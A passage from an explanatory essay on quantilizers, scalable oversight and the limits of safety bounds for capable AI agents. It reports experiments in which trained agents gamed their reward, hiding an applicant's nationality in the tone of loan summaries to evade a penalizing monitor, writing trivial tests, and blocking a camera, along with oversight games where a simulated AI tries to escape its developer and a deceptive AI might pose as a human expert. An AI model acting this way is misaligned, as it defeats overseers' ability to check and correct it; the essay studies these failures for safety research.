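A supervisor's individual decisions may be as simple as approving or rejecting a piece of work, and a person who guesses will be right about half the time. Success can still become rare over a long project. Someone who is right 90% of the time, independently on each decision, gets 100 in a row right only about once in 38,000 attempts.

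The harder problem is that nobody knows ε. The base distribution here is what people do when they see the output of a system more capable than they are, and there is no long record of such encounters. The system's output may also mislead them.

Taylor and colleagues give an example of how this could happen. Designers train a system to put food in a room, using a camera, a scale and a person who presses a button whenever food is present. The system makes an object that weighs as much as a sandwich and looks like one from where the camera and the person are. The person presses the button, which is an ordinary response, and a quantilizer that draws on human responses would probably press it too.

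Suppose a misleading report would persuade 90% of human reviewers to approve a dangerous change. An imitator of those reviewers approves it 90% of the time, so the bound for a 0.1-quantilizer is 0.9/0.1 = 9, which rules out nothing because a probability can't exceed 1. With a rare goal, designers can raise q to trade some success for safety, but in this case even q = 1 leaves a catastrophe rate of 0.9. Carey's second condition also fails, because the demonstrators make the mistake that the score leaves out.

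One proposed remedy is to give the supervisor better information. Taylor and colleagues discuss alignment researcher Paul Christiano's suggestion to train a system to produce a report alongside each action. A system that writes a story, for instance, would list the works it borrowed from, even if the list exposed plagiarism and lowered its score. Taylor and colleagues do not know what form such reports should take in general, since a report that reveals plagiarism may not reveal an offence that nobody had considered.

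### Supervision across a capability gap

Researchers use the term *scalable oversight* for methods that let people or weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones. Some recent work measures how well these methods work as the difference in ability grows.

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had language models play four games in which a guard tries to stop an opponent. In Mafia, villagers try to identify a hidden killer among them. In Debate, a judge decides which of two debaters is right. In Backdoor Code, the opponent hides a fault in a program and the guard inspects it. In Wargames, a monitor tries to prevent a simulated AI from escaping the company that built it.

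The team rated the models on the Elo scale, which comes from chess and gives a player rated 400 points lower about a 9% chance of winning. They rated each model's general ability separately from its skill in each role, and fitted lines relating the two. From these lines they estimated how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 points stronger in general ability:

| Game | Estimated success of oversight |
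|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

Even the best of these figures is barely better than chance, because a judge in Debate would be right half the time by tossing a coin. The estimates already include intermediate steps, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one that then oversees the next. Success generally falls further as the gap widens.

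If human supervisors failed as often as the guards in the other three games, and each failure caused the harm in question, ε would be between about 0.86 and 0.91. The cost bound would then rule out nothing for any q up to 0.86.

More encouragingly, in the same experiments, general ability improved the guards more than it improved their opponents in Mafia, Debate and Wargames. The reverse was true in Backdoor Code, but that was because more capable models more often wrote faulty programs that still passed the ordinary tests, not because they hid the faults any better.

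The percentages also depend on the fitted lines continuing without leveling off. The guards were AI models, not people, and the opponents behaved deceptively because their prompts told them to. The study is therefore stronger evidence that oversight gets harder as the gap widens than that humans would fail at any particular rate.

Other work is consistent with that conclusion. According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), a 2024 study of weak language models judging strong ones found that oversight works in certain regimes but breaks down when the gap between the models is too large. *Confirmation bias* describes another challenge, the tendency to favor whatever fits one's existing beliefs. This would matter for a quantilizer because the cost bound limits how much the agent amplifies its demonstrators' errors but does not remove them.

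*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) presents a protocol with formal guarantees for supervising agents that act over many steps. It combines earlier methods for cautious agents with *conformal* techniques, which use known cases to set a threshold that keeps errors below a chosen rate. Standard conformal techniques assume that new cases resemble the known ones. A system far more capable than its supervisors could break that assumption, much as it could make the record of ordinary human responses irrelevant.

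### Whether modest tasks are enough

An obvious objection is that this view gives up the tasks that matter most. Taylor herself raised the issue in her September 2015 post, asking how an organization with a superintelligent AI could use a conservative agent, such as a quantilizer, to drastically reduce existential risk, for example by shutting down rogue AI projects. She thought it would help to work out which capabilities this required and then ask whether a conservative agent could supply them.

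A commenter on *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* expects that people will need to use a first, softly optimizing general AI to help solve alignment more permanently, and then use the results to build a more powerful system. *Soft optimization* means pursuing a goal with less than full force, as a quantilizer does. But a permanent solution to alignment may itself be a discovery that humans would rarely make. The plan suits a quantilizer best if much of the work is what researchers already do well, such as running experiments and reviewing code.

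Researchers are also exploring risk-averse AIs, another kind of cautious agent. In a discussion on Forethought's newsletter, their proponents suggest that an AI might accept payment for evidence that it or another system is misaligned. They consider quantilizers similar in spirit but different in important ways, including the type of risk aversion.

Taylor's paper also proposed a more ambitious variant, "targeted-impact" quantilization, in which the designers require the agent to have a low impact only within a specified domain. MIRI's summary suggests that this might bring more of the benefits of maximization without a proportional increase in harm. But the designers have to know which domain to protect, whereas the basic quantilizer's bound on harm also covers harms they forgot.

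Modest tasks can be very valuable when an agent does them many times or very quickly. A system that matched the best tenth of programmers or accountants on routine work could do a lot of good without discovering anything new. Carey observed that systems that imitate human reasoning could basically only become faster than people, not better at thinking, but speed may be enough for a large backlog of ordinary work.

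The risk also adds up over repeated tasks. If each task has at most an ε/q probability of catastrophe, then the probability of at least one catastrophe in N tasks is at most N·ε/q. The following table uses an ε of one in a billion.

| Number of tasks | People | 0.1-quantilizer | 0.01-quantilizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁴ |
| 1 million | 10⁻³ | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 100 million | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |

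At 100 million tasks, the bound guarantees nothing for either quantilizer, even though each individual task is very safe. To guarantee that the total risk across N tasks is at most δ, the designers must set q to at least Nε/δ. For a million tasks and a total risk of 1%, q must be at least 0.1.

Engels and colleagues make a related calculation for repeated attempts to oversee powerful systems. If each attempt has the same chance of failure, the probability of keeping control falls exponentially with the number of attempts. By the same formula, a 0.01-quantilizer with the highest risk the bound allows, one in ten million per task, has an even chance of causing at least one catastrophe within about 7 million tasks.

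More tasks also bring more benefits, so a large deployment may still be worthwhile, but its designers can't judge the risk from a single task. They also have to consider harm that no single task would cause. For example, a million copies of an agent selling shares in the same minute could crash the market, even though one trader selling some shares does no damage. Watching traders one at a time would not reveal that risk.

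## The case for reaching new results through ordinary steps

Many small tasks can also add up to one large result. Hardly anyone could write a working operating system in one go, but operating systems consist of small functions, which programmers write every day. Some researchers therefore hope that an AI could take steps a person might well take and still reach results no person would produce at once.

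Suppose a discovery takes 100 steps, and a competent person gets each one right 76% of the time, independently of the others. All 100 go right about once in a trillion attempts, the same rarity as the goal that made the cost bound useless. Yet an agent that keeps the top 76% of options at every step succeeds every time, provided its score ranks right steps above wrong ones. No single choice it makes is unusual. If it can recognize a right step, it also needs only about 132 draws in all, compared with about a trillion for an agent that draws complete plans.

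The example assumes that someone can recognize a good step before seeing where it leads. The agent's safety also depends on whether harm comes from individual steps or from their combination.

### Building hard answers from easy questions

Paul Christiano's *iterated amplification* is the best-known plan of this kind. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) note that people can train a system by demonstrating a task or judging its work only if they can evaluate the task directly. For harder problems, the paper proposes building the training signal by combining solutions to easier subproblems. In a post for OpenAI, Christiano and Amodei say the method is meant for tasks that people can neither perform nor judge directly.

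A critical forum post, *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, gives a compact version of the procedure. It begins with a person, H, and a simple agent, A₀. In the amplification step, the person works on a problem with the help of many copies of A₀. In the distillation step, the designers train a faster agent, A₁, to do what that whole team does. The person then works with copies of A₁, and so on:

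Aₙ₊₁ = Distil(Amplify(H, Aₙ)).

To find out whether a large program contains a security flaw, a person could split the question into ten questions about parts of the program and give each to a helper, who splits it into ten more. Five levels of splitting would take more than 100,000 helpers, and adding more levels soon becomes impossible. Distillation keeps the work manageable because one call to the trained agent replaces a team.

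*Factored cognition* is the idea that workers can solve a complex problem by splitting it into small pieces that each make sense on their own. *Process-based supervision* applies a similar idea to training by rewarding a system for the quality of each step as well as, or instead of, the final answer.

None of these methods requires a quantilizer, but a designer who wants each small piece of work to be better than average could use one for each piece, with human answers to that piece as the base distribution. The designer would then need to work out what the cost bound guarantees for the whole task.

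### How the multiplier compounds

A designer can quantilize a long task in two ways. *Policy-level* quantilization treats a complete plan as one action and chooses from the top fraction q of plans. Carey experimented with this version, defining actions as whole policies and selecting whole recordings. *Step-level* quantilization chooses each step from the top fraction q of what a person might do next.

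When a quantilizer chooses a complete plan at once, that plan becomes at most 1/q times as likely as under the base distribution. When it chooses each step separately, each step can become up to 1/q times as likely, and these ratios multiply, so a sequence of N steps can become up to (1/q)ᴺ times as likely. For 100 steps at q = 0.01, that is 100¹⁰⁰, or 10²⁰⁰.

To hold the whole sequence to a multiplier of 100, the designer must choose q so that qᴺ = 0.01.

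| Number of steps | Multiplier if every step uses q = 0.01 | q per step for a total multiplier of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 10⁴ | 0.1 |
| 10 | 10²⁰ | 0.631 |
| 100 | 10²⁰⁰ | 0.955 |
| 1,000 | 10²⁰⁰⁰ | 0.995 |

At q = 0.955, the agent discards only the worst 4.5% of options at each step. This is close to imitating people, but it can still be useful. If people make a serious mistake on 4.5% of steps, only about one in a hundred of their 100-step projects is free of serious mistakes. The agent could avoid these mistakes in every project.

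Taylor gave an example with two choices in her September 2015 post. An agent plays two unrelated games. In each, it chooses a number between 0 and 1 and earns that number as its score. The base distribution makes all numbers equally likely, and q is one eighth.

An agent that quantilizes the pair of games picks from the top eighth of all pairs, which are those that add up to at least 1.5. An agent that quantilizes each game separately picks both numbers from the range 0.875 to 1, and such pairs make up 1/64 of the total. Suppose the hidden cost arises only when both numbers lie in that range. Under the base distribution, this happens one time in 64. The agent that quantilizes the pair incurs the cost one time in eight, so its multiplier is 8. The other agent incurs it every time, so its multiplier is 64.

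The separate choices earn more, with an expected total of 1.875 compared with 1.67 for the pair. But if the designer raises q to 0.354 in each game to bring the multiplier down to 8, the separate choices earn only 1.65. Splitting a task into steps therefore gains nothing if the designer wants the same protection against every possible hidden cost. Reliable success at a one-in-a-trillion goal needs a ratio of at least a trillion, whether the agent makes one choice or a hundred.

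### When harm adds up step by step

Splitting does help if the designer can assume that the hidden cost is *additive*, meaning that the total is the sum of a separate cost for each step. The square in Taylor's example isn't additive, because neither number is harmful without the other.

Suppose that the steps are separate choices, like the two games, so that one choice doesn't alter the options in the next. The single-choice bound limits the expected cost of step i to 1/q times what the base distribution would incur at that step. Adding up over all the steps gives

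Σᵢ E_Q[cᵢ] ≤ (1/q) · Σᵢ E_γ[cᵢ].

The factor 1/q is the same in every term, so it comes out of the sum and doesn't compound. For 100 steps at q = 0.01, the limit on expected harm is 100 times that of the base distribution, not the 10²⁰⁰ times that compounding would give. Under this assumption, the limit for the one-in-a-trillion discovery that takes 100 steps at q = 0.76 is only 1.32 times the harm of an ordinary failed attempt.

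However, the assumption excludes harm that comes from the result itself. A hundred laboratory procedures that are each harmless might produce a dangerous virus, but under additive cost the whole sequence would count as harmless.

Taylor's own example of the danger is a stock-trading agent that buys or sells one share of Google every minute. The base distribution gives each choice a probability of one half. Another computer happens to record the trades in a file, with a 0 for each purchase and a 1 for each sale, and runs the file as a program after a million trades. If the recorded 0s and 1s match the source code of a dangerous AI, the computer runs that AI.

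Every trade in the fatal sequence is ordinary, and the agent is at most twice as likely as the base distribution to make each one. Yet it is 2^1,000,000 times as likely to make the whole sequence, a number with more than 300,000 digits. A designer who assumed that the harms of separate trades add up would wrongly conclude that the agent causes at most twice the expected harm.

Taylor did not think quantilizing each trade separately would lead to this disaster. Such an agent ranks each trade by its own expected profit, so it would write the program only if the profitable trades happened to encode it. She thought separate quantilization was usually not dangerous, and asked whether some assumption could allow it while still excluding the trading case. Her intuition is plausible as long as the score for each trade depends only on that trade. If the score also counts what the trade makes possible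 later, an agent has a reason to coordinate its steps.

### Kosoy's version for changing situations

In most long tasks, each step changes the situation for the next one. The standard model for such tasks is a *Markov decision process*. It consists of states and actions, and the probability of reaching each new state depends only on the current state and the action taken. In *Computing an exact quantilal policy* (2018), Vanessa Kosoy completed a version of quantilization for processes with finitely many states.

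Kosoy assumes that the hidden cost has the same form as the reward. Every state has an unknown, nonnegative penalty, and the total cost is the sum of the penalties of the states the agent visits, discounted at the same rate as rewards. The base distribution is a reference policy, such as human behavior, whose expected hidden cost is at most η. The agent looks for the policy with the best guaranteed value, whatever the penalties are.

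The agent can find that value from how long each policy spends in each state, with later time counting for less. If M is the largest number of times by which the agent's share of time in any state exceeds the reference policy's share, then

guaranteed value = expected reward − η·M.

The worst case puts the whole penalty on the state with the largest ratio. This resembles Taylor's guarantee for a single choice, where the subtracted term was k/q. If the agent spends any time in a state that the reference policy never visits, M is infinite and there is no guarantee.

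Kosoy calls the best policy *quantilal*. An ordinary quantilizer samples from the top fraction of a list, but a quantilal policy can't simply do this because the rules of the process restrict which shares of time are possible. The policy may have to randomize, but if later time is discounted at a constant rate, it need only depend on the current state.

Kosoy showed earlier that a computer can approximate the policy in polynomial time, meaning the computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The later post gives an exact method that uses linear programming, a technique for maximizing a linear quantity under linear constraints. The unknowns are the guaranteed value and the share of time the agent spends taking each action in each state. One set of constraints makes the shares consistent with the process. Another excludes states that the reference policy never visits,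 and a third keeps the guaranteed value no higher than what the agent would get if the penalty fell on any one state. The solution gives the probability of each action in each state.

So quantilizing a known process is not fundamentally harder than maximizing in it. But the size of the problem includes the number of states, which would be enormous for a laboratory or an economy. The agent must also know how the process works.

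The guarantee also depends on what counts as a state. If the description of the stock market leaves out the file of trades, no penalty on states can represent the harm. If the designer includes the file, there are 2^1,000,000 possible files, and M becomes enormous for an agent that reliably writes the dangerous one, so the model correctly gives no useful guarantee.

Rare goals make M large, just as they make the probability ratio large for a single choice. Under Kosoy's assumption, the multiplier doesn't grow just because a task is long, but it still grows if the agent has to reach an unusual state.

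### Choosing among corrupted rewards

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies agents that act over many steps and observe a false reward in some states. In one example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then gives the highest possible reading.

In their simplest setting, the agent can go to any state and stay there. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and at most m of n states show a false reward. The agent visits every state, lists those whose observed reward is at least some threshold t, picks one at random and remains in it. The proof assumes that good states are plentiful, so that at least a fraction 1 − t of all states are on the list. Even if all m corrupt states are on it too and have a true reward of zero, the agent's expected true reward is at least

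t · (1 − m/((1 − t)n)).

This is highest at t = 1 − √(m/n), where the agent loses at most 1 − (1 − √(m/n))² compared with an agent that knew the true rewards. If 0.1% of the states are corrupt, the loss is at most about 0.06. Under the same conditions, an agent that maximizes observed reward can lose nearly everything.

Most tasks do not let an agent collect reward by standing still. Everitt and colleagues show that sampling among high-scoring policies can fail in such tasks. If there are many ways into and out of the shower, many policies collect reward there, and they may outnumber all the others. A random pick then only selects a route to the shower. Their more general agent therefore samples among policies that get their reward from different sets of states. Its guarantee can be very weak, because an agent that has to travel spends little time in any one rewarding state, and they call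 the design unsuitable for practical use.

One experiment tested quantilizing agents on a small grid with one corrupt tile, whose observed reward was 1 and true reward was 0. The grid also had one, two or four goal tiles with a true reward of 0.9, and empty tiles with a true reward of 0.1. The table shows the average true reward over 100 runs of a million steps each. Q-learning is a standard reinforcement learning method that maximizes observed reward.

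| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Quantilizer, t = 0.2 | Quantilizer, t = 0.5 | Quantilizer, t = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.378 | 0.133 | 0.049 |
| 2 | 0.031 | 0.594 | 0.621 | 0.504 |
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.738 | 0.666 | 0.765 |

The quantilizers did better in every case, although their results varied a lot between runs. They gained least when there was only one goal tile, and in that case a strict threshold removed most of their advantage. Random choice protects the agent only when good states outnumber the corrupt ones that look equally good. For an unprecedented goal, good states may be as scarce as the single goal tile, or much scarcer.

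### Drift into unfamiliar situations

Step-level quantilization has a further problem when each choice changes the next situation. Suppose researchers choose an untested technique over a standard one 10% of the time at each step, and untested techniques score higher. A 0.1-quantilizer then chooses the untested technique every time. After ten steps, it is in a situation that only one in ten billion human projects would reach.

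The bound still applies to the eleventh step, even with additive cost, but it now limits the agent's harm to ten times the harm a person would do in that strange laboratory. If a person there would cause an accident one time in five, the bound on the agent's chance of an accident is 2, which rules out nothing because a probability can't exceed 1. The designers don't know the true rate, because nobody has worked in such a laboratory. The agent's base distribution is a trained model's guess about what people would do there.

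People also reach unprecedented situations through ordinary steps, as they do in scientific research. When a result looks odd, a careful researcher repeats the measurement or asks a colleague. An imitator could carry these habits into a new laboratory. A quantilizer might discard them, since repeating a measurement seldom scores as well as taking a bold next step. This is a reason to keep q close to 1 at every step, or to write a score that rewards caution.

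The last step may also be to build another agent. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve quantilization when it improves itself or builds new agents. Writing an optimization program is ordinary for a programmer. If the program turns out to be a powerful maximizer, restricting the steps that produced it does not restrict what it does.

Kosoy's formula penalizes drift, because M grows when an agent spends time in states the reference policy rarely reaches. But a designer who wants a discovery also wants the agent to end up somewhere new, so a strict limit on M would prevent discoveries as well as accidents.

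### An experiment on approval of single steps

Some recent work tries to stop an agent from coordinating its steps in harmful ways without limiting how unusual the result can be. In a Google DeepMind paper, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested one such method, "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval" (MONA), on tasks where an agent can cheat the score by combining two or more steps.

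Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose each step to maximize the sum of all later rewards, so the agent can learn to take a first step only because it makes cheating possible at the second. MONA trains each step only on its own reward. That reward includes an overseer's judgment of how useful the step will be later, which keeps the agent from being shortsighted. The overseer must not base this judgment on what happens after the step. The agent can therefore learn long plans, but only ones made of steps whose value the overseer can see in advance.

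In one experiment with simulated loan applications, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, had to rewrite each application without stating the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it using only the rewritten text. A second model penalized any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that the correct decision always matched nationality but matched the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time, so an agent could earn more reward by hiding nationality in the rewritten text. They trained five agents with each method and gave both methods the same rewards.

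The agents from ordinary training scored higher than is possible without knowing nationality, yet their average penalty for mentioning it was below 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. They had learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary. For example, a summary for an English applicant described the same finances in more doubtful terms than one for a Welsh applicant. When the researchers changed only the nationality, these agents' performance fell sharply. The MONA agents reached about the best score possible without nationality, and the change did not affect their performance.

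In another experiment, the model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Over ten runs, ordinary training produced correct but trivial tests and poor programs that passed them. MONA agents had lower measured scores but did better on separate, high-quality tests. In a third task, a simulated agent had to push one block into a hole under a camera. Ordinary agents learned to block the camera and push in two blocks. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduced the difference between ordinary and MONA agents on this task.

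Farquhar and colleagues prove that, under MONA, an agent has no incentive to influence later states or rewards, though it may still have an incentive to influence the current approval. In Taylor's trading example, an agent trained this way would have no reason to sell a share now to complete a program later. MONA therefore removes one reason to expect harmless-looking steps to combine badly, but they could still do so by accident, so it does not make hidden cost additive.

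The protection disappeared when approval depended on outcomes. In a variant of the loan task, the researchers let a fixed copy of the model finish the task and used the result as the approval for the first step. The agent again learned to convey nationality through tone, because that changed the copy's decision. So a designer can't improve the approval just by checking how things turned out.

The evidence is limited. The language-model tasks had only two steps, the researchers designed them so that cheating would earn more reward, and the programming model started with an instruction to write bad code. One loan experiment accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalizing them, and ordinary training still produced hidden signals. The model's earlier tendencies therefore seem to be a better explanation than the penalty for why it didn't mention nationality.

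MONA also offers no protection against a single step that fools the overseer. In the programming task, for example, the agent could copy the expected test results into its program. Each step has to be small enough for the overseer to judge, and well below the size at which one step could do unacceptable harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that short-sighted training with approval significantly reduces the scope for such failures, but predicts that a highly powerful agent could still exploit the approval.

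The main drawback for discoveries is that the overseer has to recognize the value of each step. In a 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo played a move, now known as Move 37, that baffled top players but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA would find such a move difficult or impossible to learn. The agent in the 100-step example needed a score that was higher for right steps, and there may be no such score for the most original steps until the work is finished.

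### Faster thought or better thought

Carey's point that imitation makes thought faster but not better applies to the safest form of the step-by-step approach, in which an agent imitates human reasoning without selection. In *When to use quantilization*, he noted that only exact imitation has any guarantee when hidden effects could be either enormously good or enormously bad. He saw this as a reason to pursue factored cognition and brain emulation, even though imitation doesn't improve the quality of thought.

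In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter argue that even advanced imitators of humans would probably not cause human extinction, and they answer six arguments to the contrary. If they are right, a designer could run imitators very fast on small questions with less worry about each imitator, though a very large organization of them might still do things that no person does.

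Supporters of amplification can reply that enough fast thinking, if well organized, produces better thinking. A thousand researchers who share their notes can check a proof that none of them could check alone. Amplification trains the next agent on the work of such a team, so each new agent starts with abilities that no single member of the team had. An overseer can also recognize a good step without being able to invent it, which is why Farquhar and colleagues think MONA could outperform imitation.

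The reply works best for problems that somebody knows how to divide. For example, a security review of a large program can be divided by giving each part its own reviewer. It is less clear how to divide the search for a new scientific concept, since whoever writes the smaller questions may already need the concept. MIRI published a broader critique of Christiano's plan, arguing that each difficulty has a local answer but no concrete version of the plan answers all of them at once. Christiano and Amodei described their early tests as preliminary.

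## The case for a more capable base distribution

Designers could change the base distribution so that a rare achievement is no longer rare, instead of splitting it into common steps. Chemists routinely solve problems that almost nobody else could, so an agent that samples from chemists' plans needs far less selection to solve them than one that samples from everybody's. Designers could go further by asking a language model for the work of an exceptional chemist, training a model on the best outputs of an earlier one, or quantilizing repeatedly.

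Each of these methods is meant to raise the base success rate, p. But the cost bound then limits harm relative to the new distribution, so the designers need to know how often the new distribution causes catastrophes.

### What conditioning changes

To *condition* a distribution on a fact means to keep only the cases where the fact holds and rescale their probabilities so that they sum to one. Suppose a fraction r of all authors are experts. Then

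γ(a | expert) = γ(a and expert)/r ≤ γ(a)/r.

Conditioning on expertise therefore makes an action at most 1/r times as likely, which is the same cap as for a quantilizer with q = r. If the agent then quantilizes the experts' actions, the combined cap is 1/(rq). With one expert in a million authors and a q of one in a thousand, the agent can make an action up to a billion times as likely as it was among all authors. If the designers know only how safe authors in general are, this gives them no better safety guarantee than sampling from the top billionth of all authors' actions.

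Conditioning on experts helps if there is separate evidence about them. Suppose one adult in a thousand is a surgeon. If a random adult tried to remove an appendix, the patient would probably die, so ε is close to 1 and the bound after conditioning is close to 1,000. But hospitals record what happens when surgeons operate, and those records might show a death rate of one in a thousand. In this case conditioning both raises p and lowers ε. No such records exist for a discovery that no expert has made.

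### Asking a language model for superhuman work

Nobody knows how to write down a trusted distribution over plans. In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a July 2022 post listed on GreaterWrong, Adam Jermyn proposed instead training a language model on human text and prompting it with a description of a good person attempting the task. The model might still continue with the plan of someone who only believes they are good.

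With q near 1, such a system does what a random good person would do. Jermyn thought it was very unlikely to take over the world, but equally unlikely to solve problems in quantum chemistry. If the prompt describes an unusually capable person, the system performs as well as the best humans, but with more risk. For example, the model might write as a biologist who invents something beneficial that also makes engineered pandemics more likely. Jermyn noted that the same risk arises whenever people gain new abilities.

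As q shrinks, the output may come from a simulated biologist more capable than any likely to exist, or from a real one having the best insight of their life. In Jermyn's worst case, it comes from a deceptive AI pretending to be a brilliant and good biologist.

Harder requests make the worst case more likely, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose the model assigns a one-in-a-million probability that the author is an AI posing as a human expert, and that such an AI could do the requested work half the time, no matter how hard it is.

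| Human authors who could do the work | Chance that successful work comes from the simulated AI |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 200,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 3 |
| 1 in a trillion | nearly certain |

The simulated AI is equally improbable in every row. It becomes the most likely explanation because the human explanations become even less probable. The result holds whether the designers condition on success or quantilize for it.

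*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) treats the prediction of other AI systems as a potentially fatal problem for this approach, but still regards careful conditioning as the safest route to slightly superhuman ability. The table suggests that the claim is limited to "slightly" because, just beyond the human range, a talented person is still more likely than a deceptive AI to be the author. But the model's developers have to keep their requests within that range, and so does everyone else who uses an equally good model. Someone who asks for stock prices in the year they plan to retire may unintentionally be asking for text from a world full of advanced AI.

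Jermyn concluded that quantilizers don't make generative models much more useful for alignment. One commenter replied that, if safety was already solved, designers might avoid the computation involved by training a student model on the filtered outputs. Another suggested asking the model for the work of a "pretty good" biologist and training it on its own outputs, so that the biology it produced in response would gradually improve. The commenter didn't know whether this would be safer.

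Jermyn thought a gradual path might avoid a sudden switch from simulating a person to simulating a deceptive AI, and he preferred it to asking for superhuman work directly. But he did not find it very comforting, because such a path could also lead from an ordinary person to a very dangerous model.

### Ten rounds of mild selection

Suppose the designers quantilize a base distribution γ₀ with q = 0.1, train a new model to reproduce the result exactly, and use that model as the next base distribution, γ₁. Each round makes an action at most ten times as likely as the round before did, so after n rounds

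γₙ(a) ≤ γ₀(a)/qⁿ.

After ten rounds at q = 0.1, an action can be up to 10¹⁰ times as likely as under the original distribution. If the score stays the same throughout, the top tenth of the top tenth is the top hundredth, so ten rounds are equivalent to one round at q = 10⁻¹⁰. The following table starts from a base catastrophe rate of one in a billion.

| Rounds | Largest ratio to the original | Bound on the catastrophe rate |
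|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ |
| 6 | 10⁶ | 10⁻³ |
| 9 | 10⁹ | 1 |
| 10 | 10¹⁰ | 10 |

Repetition takes less computation than a direct search but is no safer. A direct search at q = 10⁻¹⁰ needs about ten billion draws for each action it returns, whereas each round of repetition needs only about ten for each training example. A trained copy is also never exact, and it may give some probability to actions that the original never produced, in which case even the limit of 10¹⁰ fails.

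To keep the guarantee, designers have to show after each round that the new distribution is safe. By the rule of three, they would need about three billion harmless draws to show that its catastrophe rate is still below one in a billion. They could instead filter out dangerous actions. With q = 0.1, a filter that catches nine in ten catastrophic actions roughly cancels the tenfold increase from one round. But the catastrophic actions that remain are the ones that filter misses, so each round needs a better filter than the last.

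### Recursive quantilizers

Abram Demski, who worked at MIRI, proposed that the system itself could improve the base distribution. In a July 2018 post, he considered designers who want to quantilize but do not know which distribution is safe. They could have the system learn one, but learning is a search that might exploit errors, so they would quantilize that search too. That search needs its own safe distribution, and so on without end.

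Demski formalized the idea in *Learning Normativity*. He wanted a system that could learn correct behavior even though no single kind of feedback is fully reliable. Children learn a language this way, from speakers who make mistakes and from grammar rules that have exceptions. People also recognize correct usage better than they produce it, which gives a learner some room to surpass its teachers.

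A revised version appeared in December 2020, in *Recursive Quantilizers II*. The system selects among question-answering programs. Each one can answer ordinary questions, and it can also propose a safe distribution over such programs or a way to score them. The procedure has four steps:

1. People supply a first safe distribution over programs and a first scoring rule.
2. The system quantilizes, which gives a new distribution over programs.
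3. It draws two programs from the new distribution, takes a scoring rule from one and a safe distribution from the other, and quantilizes again.
4. It repeats the third step until further rounds change nothing.

Separate draws prevent any program from judging itself. To make the procedure practical, the designers would train a faster model to approximate each new distribution, as in iterated amplification. But amplification keeps a person in charge of every stage, whereas Demski wanted a system that could improve on how humans deliberate.

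Demski listed serious problems with his own proposal. As in the ten-round example, the bound on catastrophe weakens with each round until it guarantees nothing. He suggested that if each round gets better at detecting catastrophes, the risks might shrink so fast that their sum stays negligible. A commenter on the post suggested requiring each new program to halve the risk, which would keep the total over all rounds below twice the risk of the first.

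With q = 0.1, the cost bound alone would let the risk grow tenfold in a round, so to expect the risk to halve instead, the designers need a reason to believe that it is twenty times lower than the bound allows. Demski did not see how to argue for an improvement of that size. The system's own estimates of its risk can't provide that reason, since one bad estimate early in the chain could lead to errors in every later round.

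Random choice adds another problem, because a poor scoring rule drawn by chance selects poor programs, which then propose worse scoring rules. Demski also expected many programs to have coherent values quite different from human ones. If these programs are more common than the few that fit human feedback well, the safe distribution's catastrophe rate exceeds the q needed to find the good ones, and the bound guarantees nothing from the first round.

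The same comment proposed searching only among small modifications of a program that people already trust. The designers would then need catastrophic programs to be rare among those modifications, which is easier to believe than that good programs are common overall. But a program could give the same answers as a trusted one except for a single recommendation that corrupts its successors. People would also have to give useful feedback about scoring rules for scoring rules, which Demski accepted was a significant barrier. By the end of the post, he suspected that quantilizers were the wrong starting point.

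### Can a person be too predictable?

A base distribution of human behavior also needs variety, and a more accurate model may provide less of it. A commenter on quantilization asked what happens when a model predicts with near certainty that a person will do X, which leaves the quantilizer almost nothing to select from. If the model is less accurate, the variety in its predictions may reflect its errors more than anything the person might do.

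Suppose a model gives X a probability of 0.999. A 0.01-quantilizer does X at least 90% of the time, because the alternatives have a total probability of only 0.001, a tenth of the 0.01 it samples from. It can avoid X altogether only if q is 0.001 or less, and it then chooses entirely from the part of the distribution where the model's mistakes are most likely to matter.

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, replied that when people don't carry out a plan, it is often because they didn't think of it rather than because they judged it bad. Designers could therefore ask what a person would do in varied circumstances, such as if a list of options were reordered, the room were slightly warmer, or the person had just thought of some random word. The resulting spread of actions would be the base distribution.

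Shah conceded that each variation can go wrong, as when changing the temperature spoils a decision about whether to wear a jacket. He thought most cases would be fine, especially if designers chose different variations for different tasks. Varying the conditions restores variety among things the person could have done, but p is still zero for a discovery the person would not make in any mood or at any temperature.

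### When the imitator differs from the person

The designers' evidence about safety usually concerns people, but a quantilizer draws from a model of people. Reinforcement learning for language models usually keeps the agent's KL divergence from a predictive model small. In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show that an agent can have a small KL divergence from a model of a trusted person even when its divergence from the actual person is infinite.

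Suppose there is a button that the person never presses. The model is trained on a limited number of the person's decisions, so it still gives a press some probability. *Laplace's rule*, a standard estimate for events that have not happened yet, puts that probability at about 1/N after N decisions without a press, or about one in a million after a million decisions. A quantilizer with q equal to one in a million could then press the button every time. This makes a press a million times as likely as it is under the model, which the cost bound allows, but infinitely more likely than it is for the actual person.

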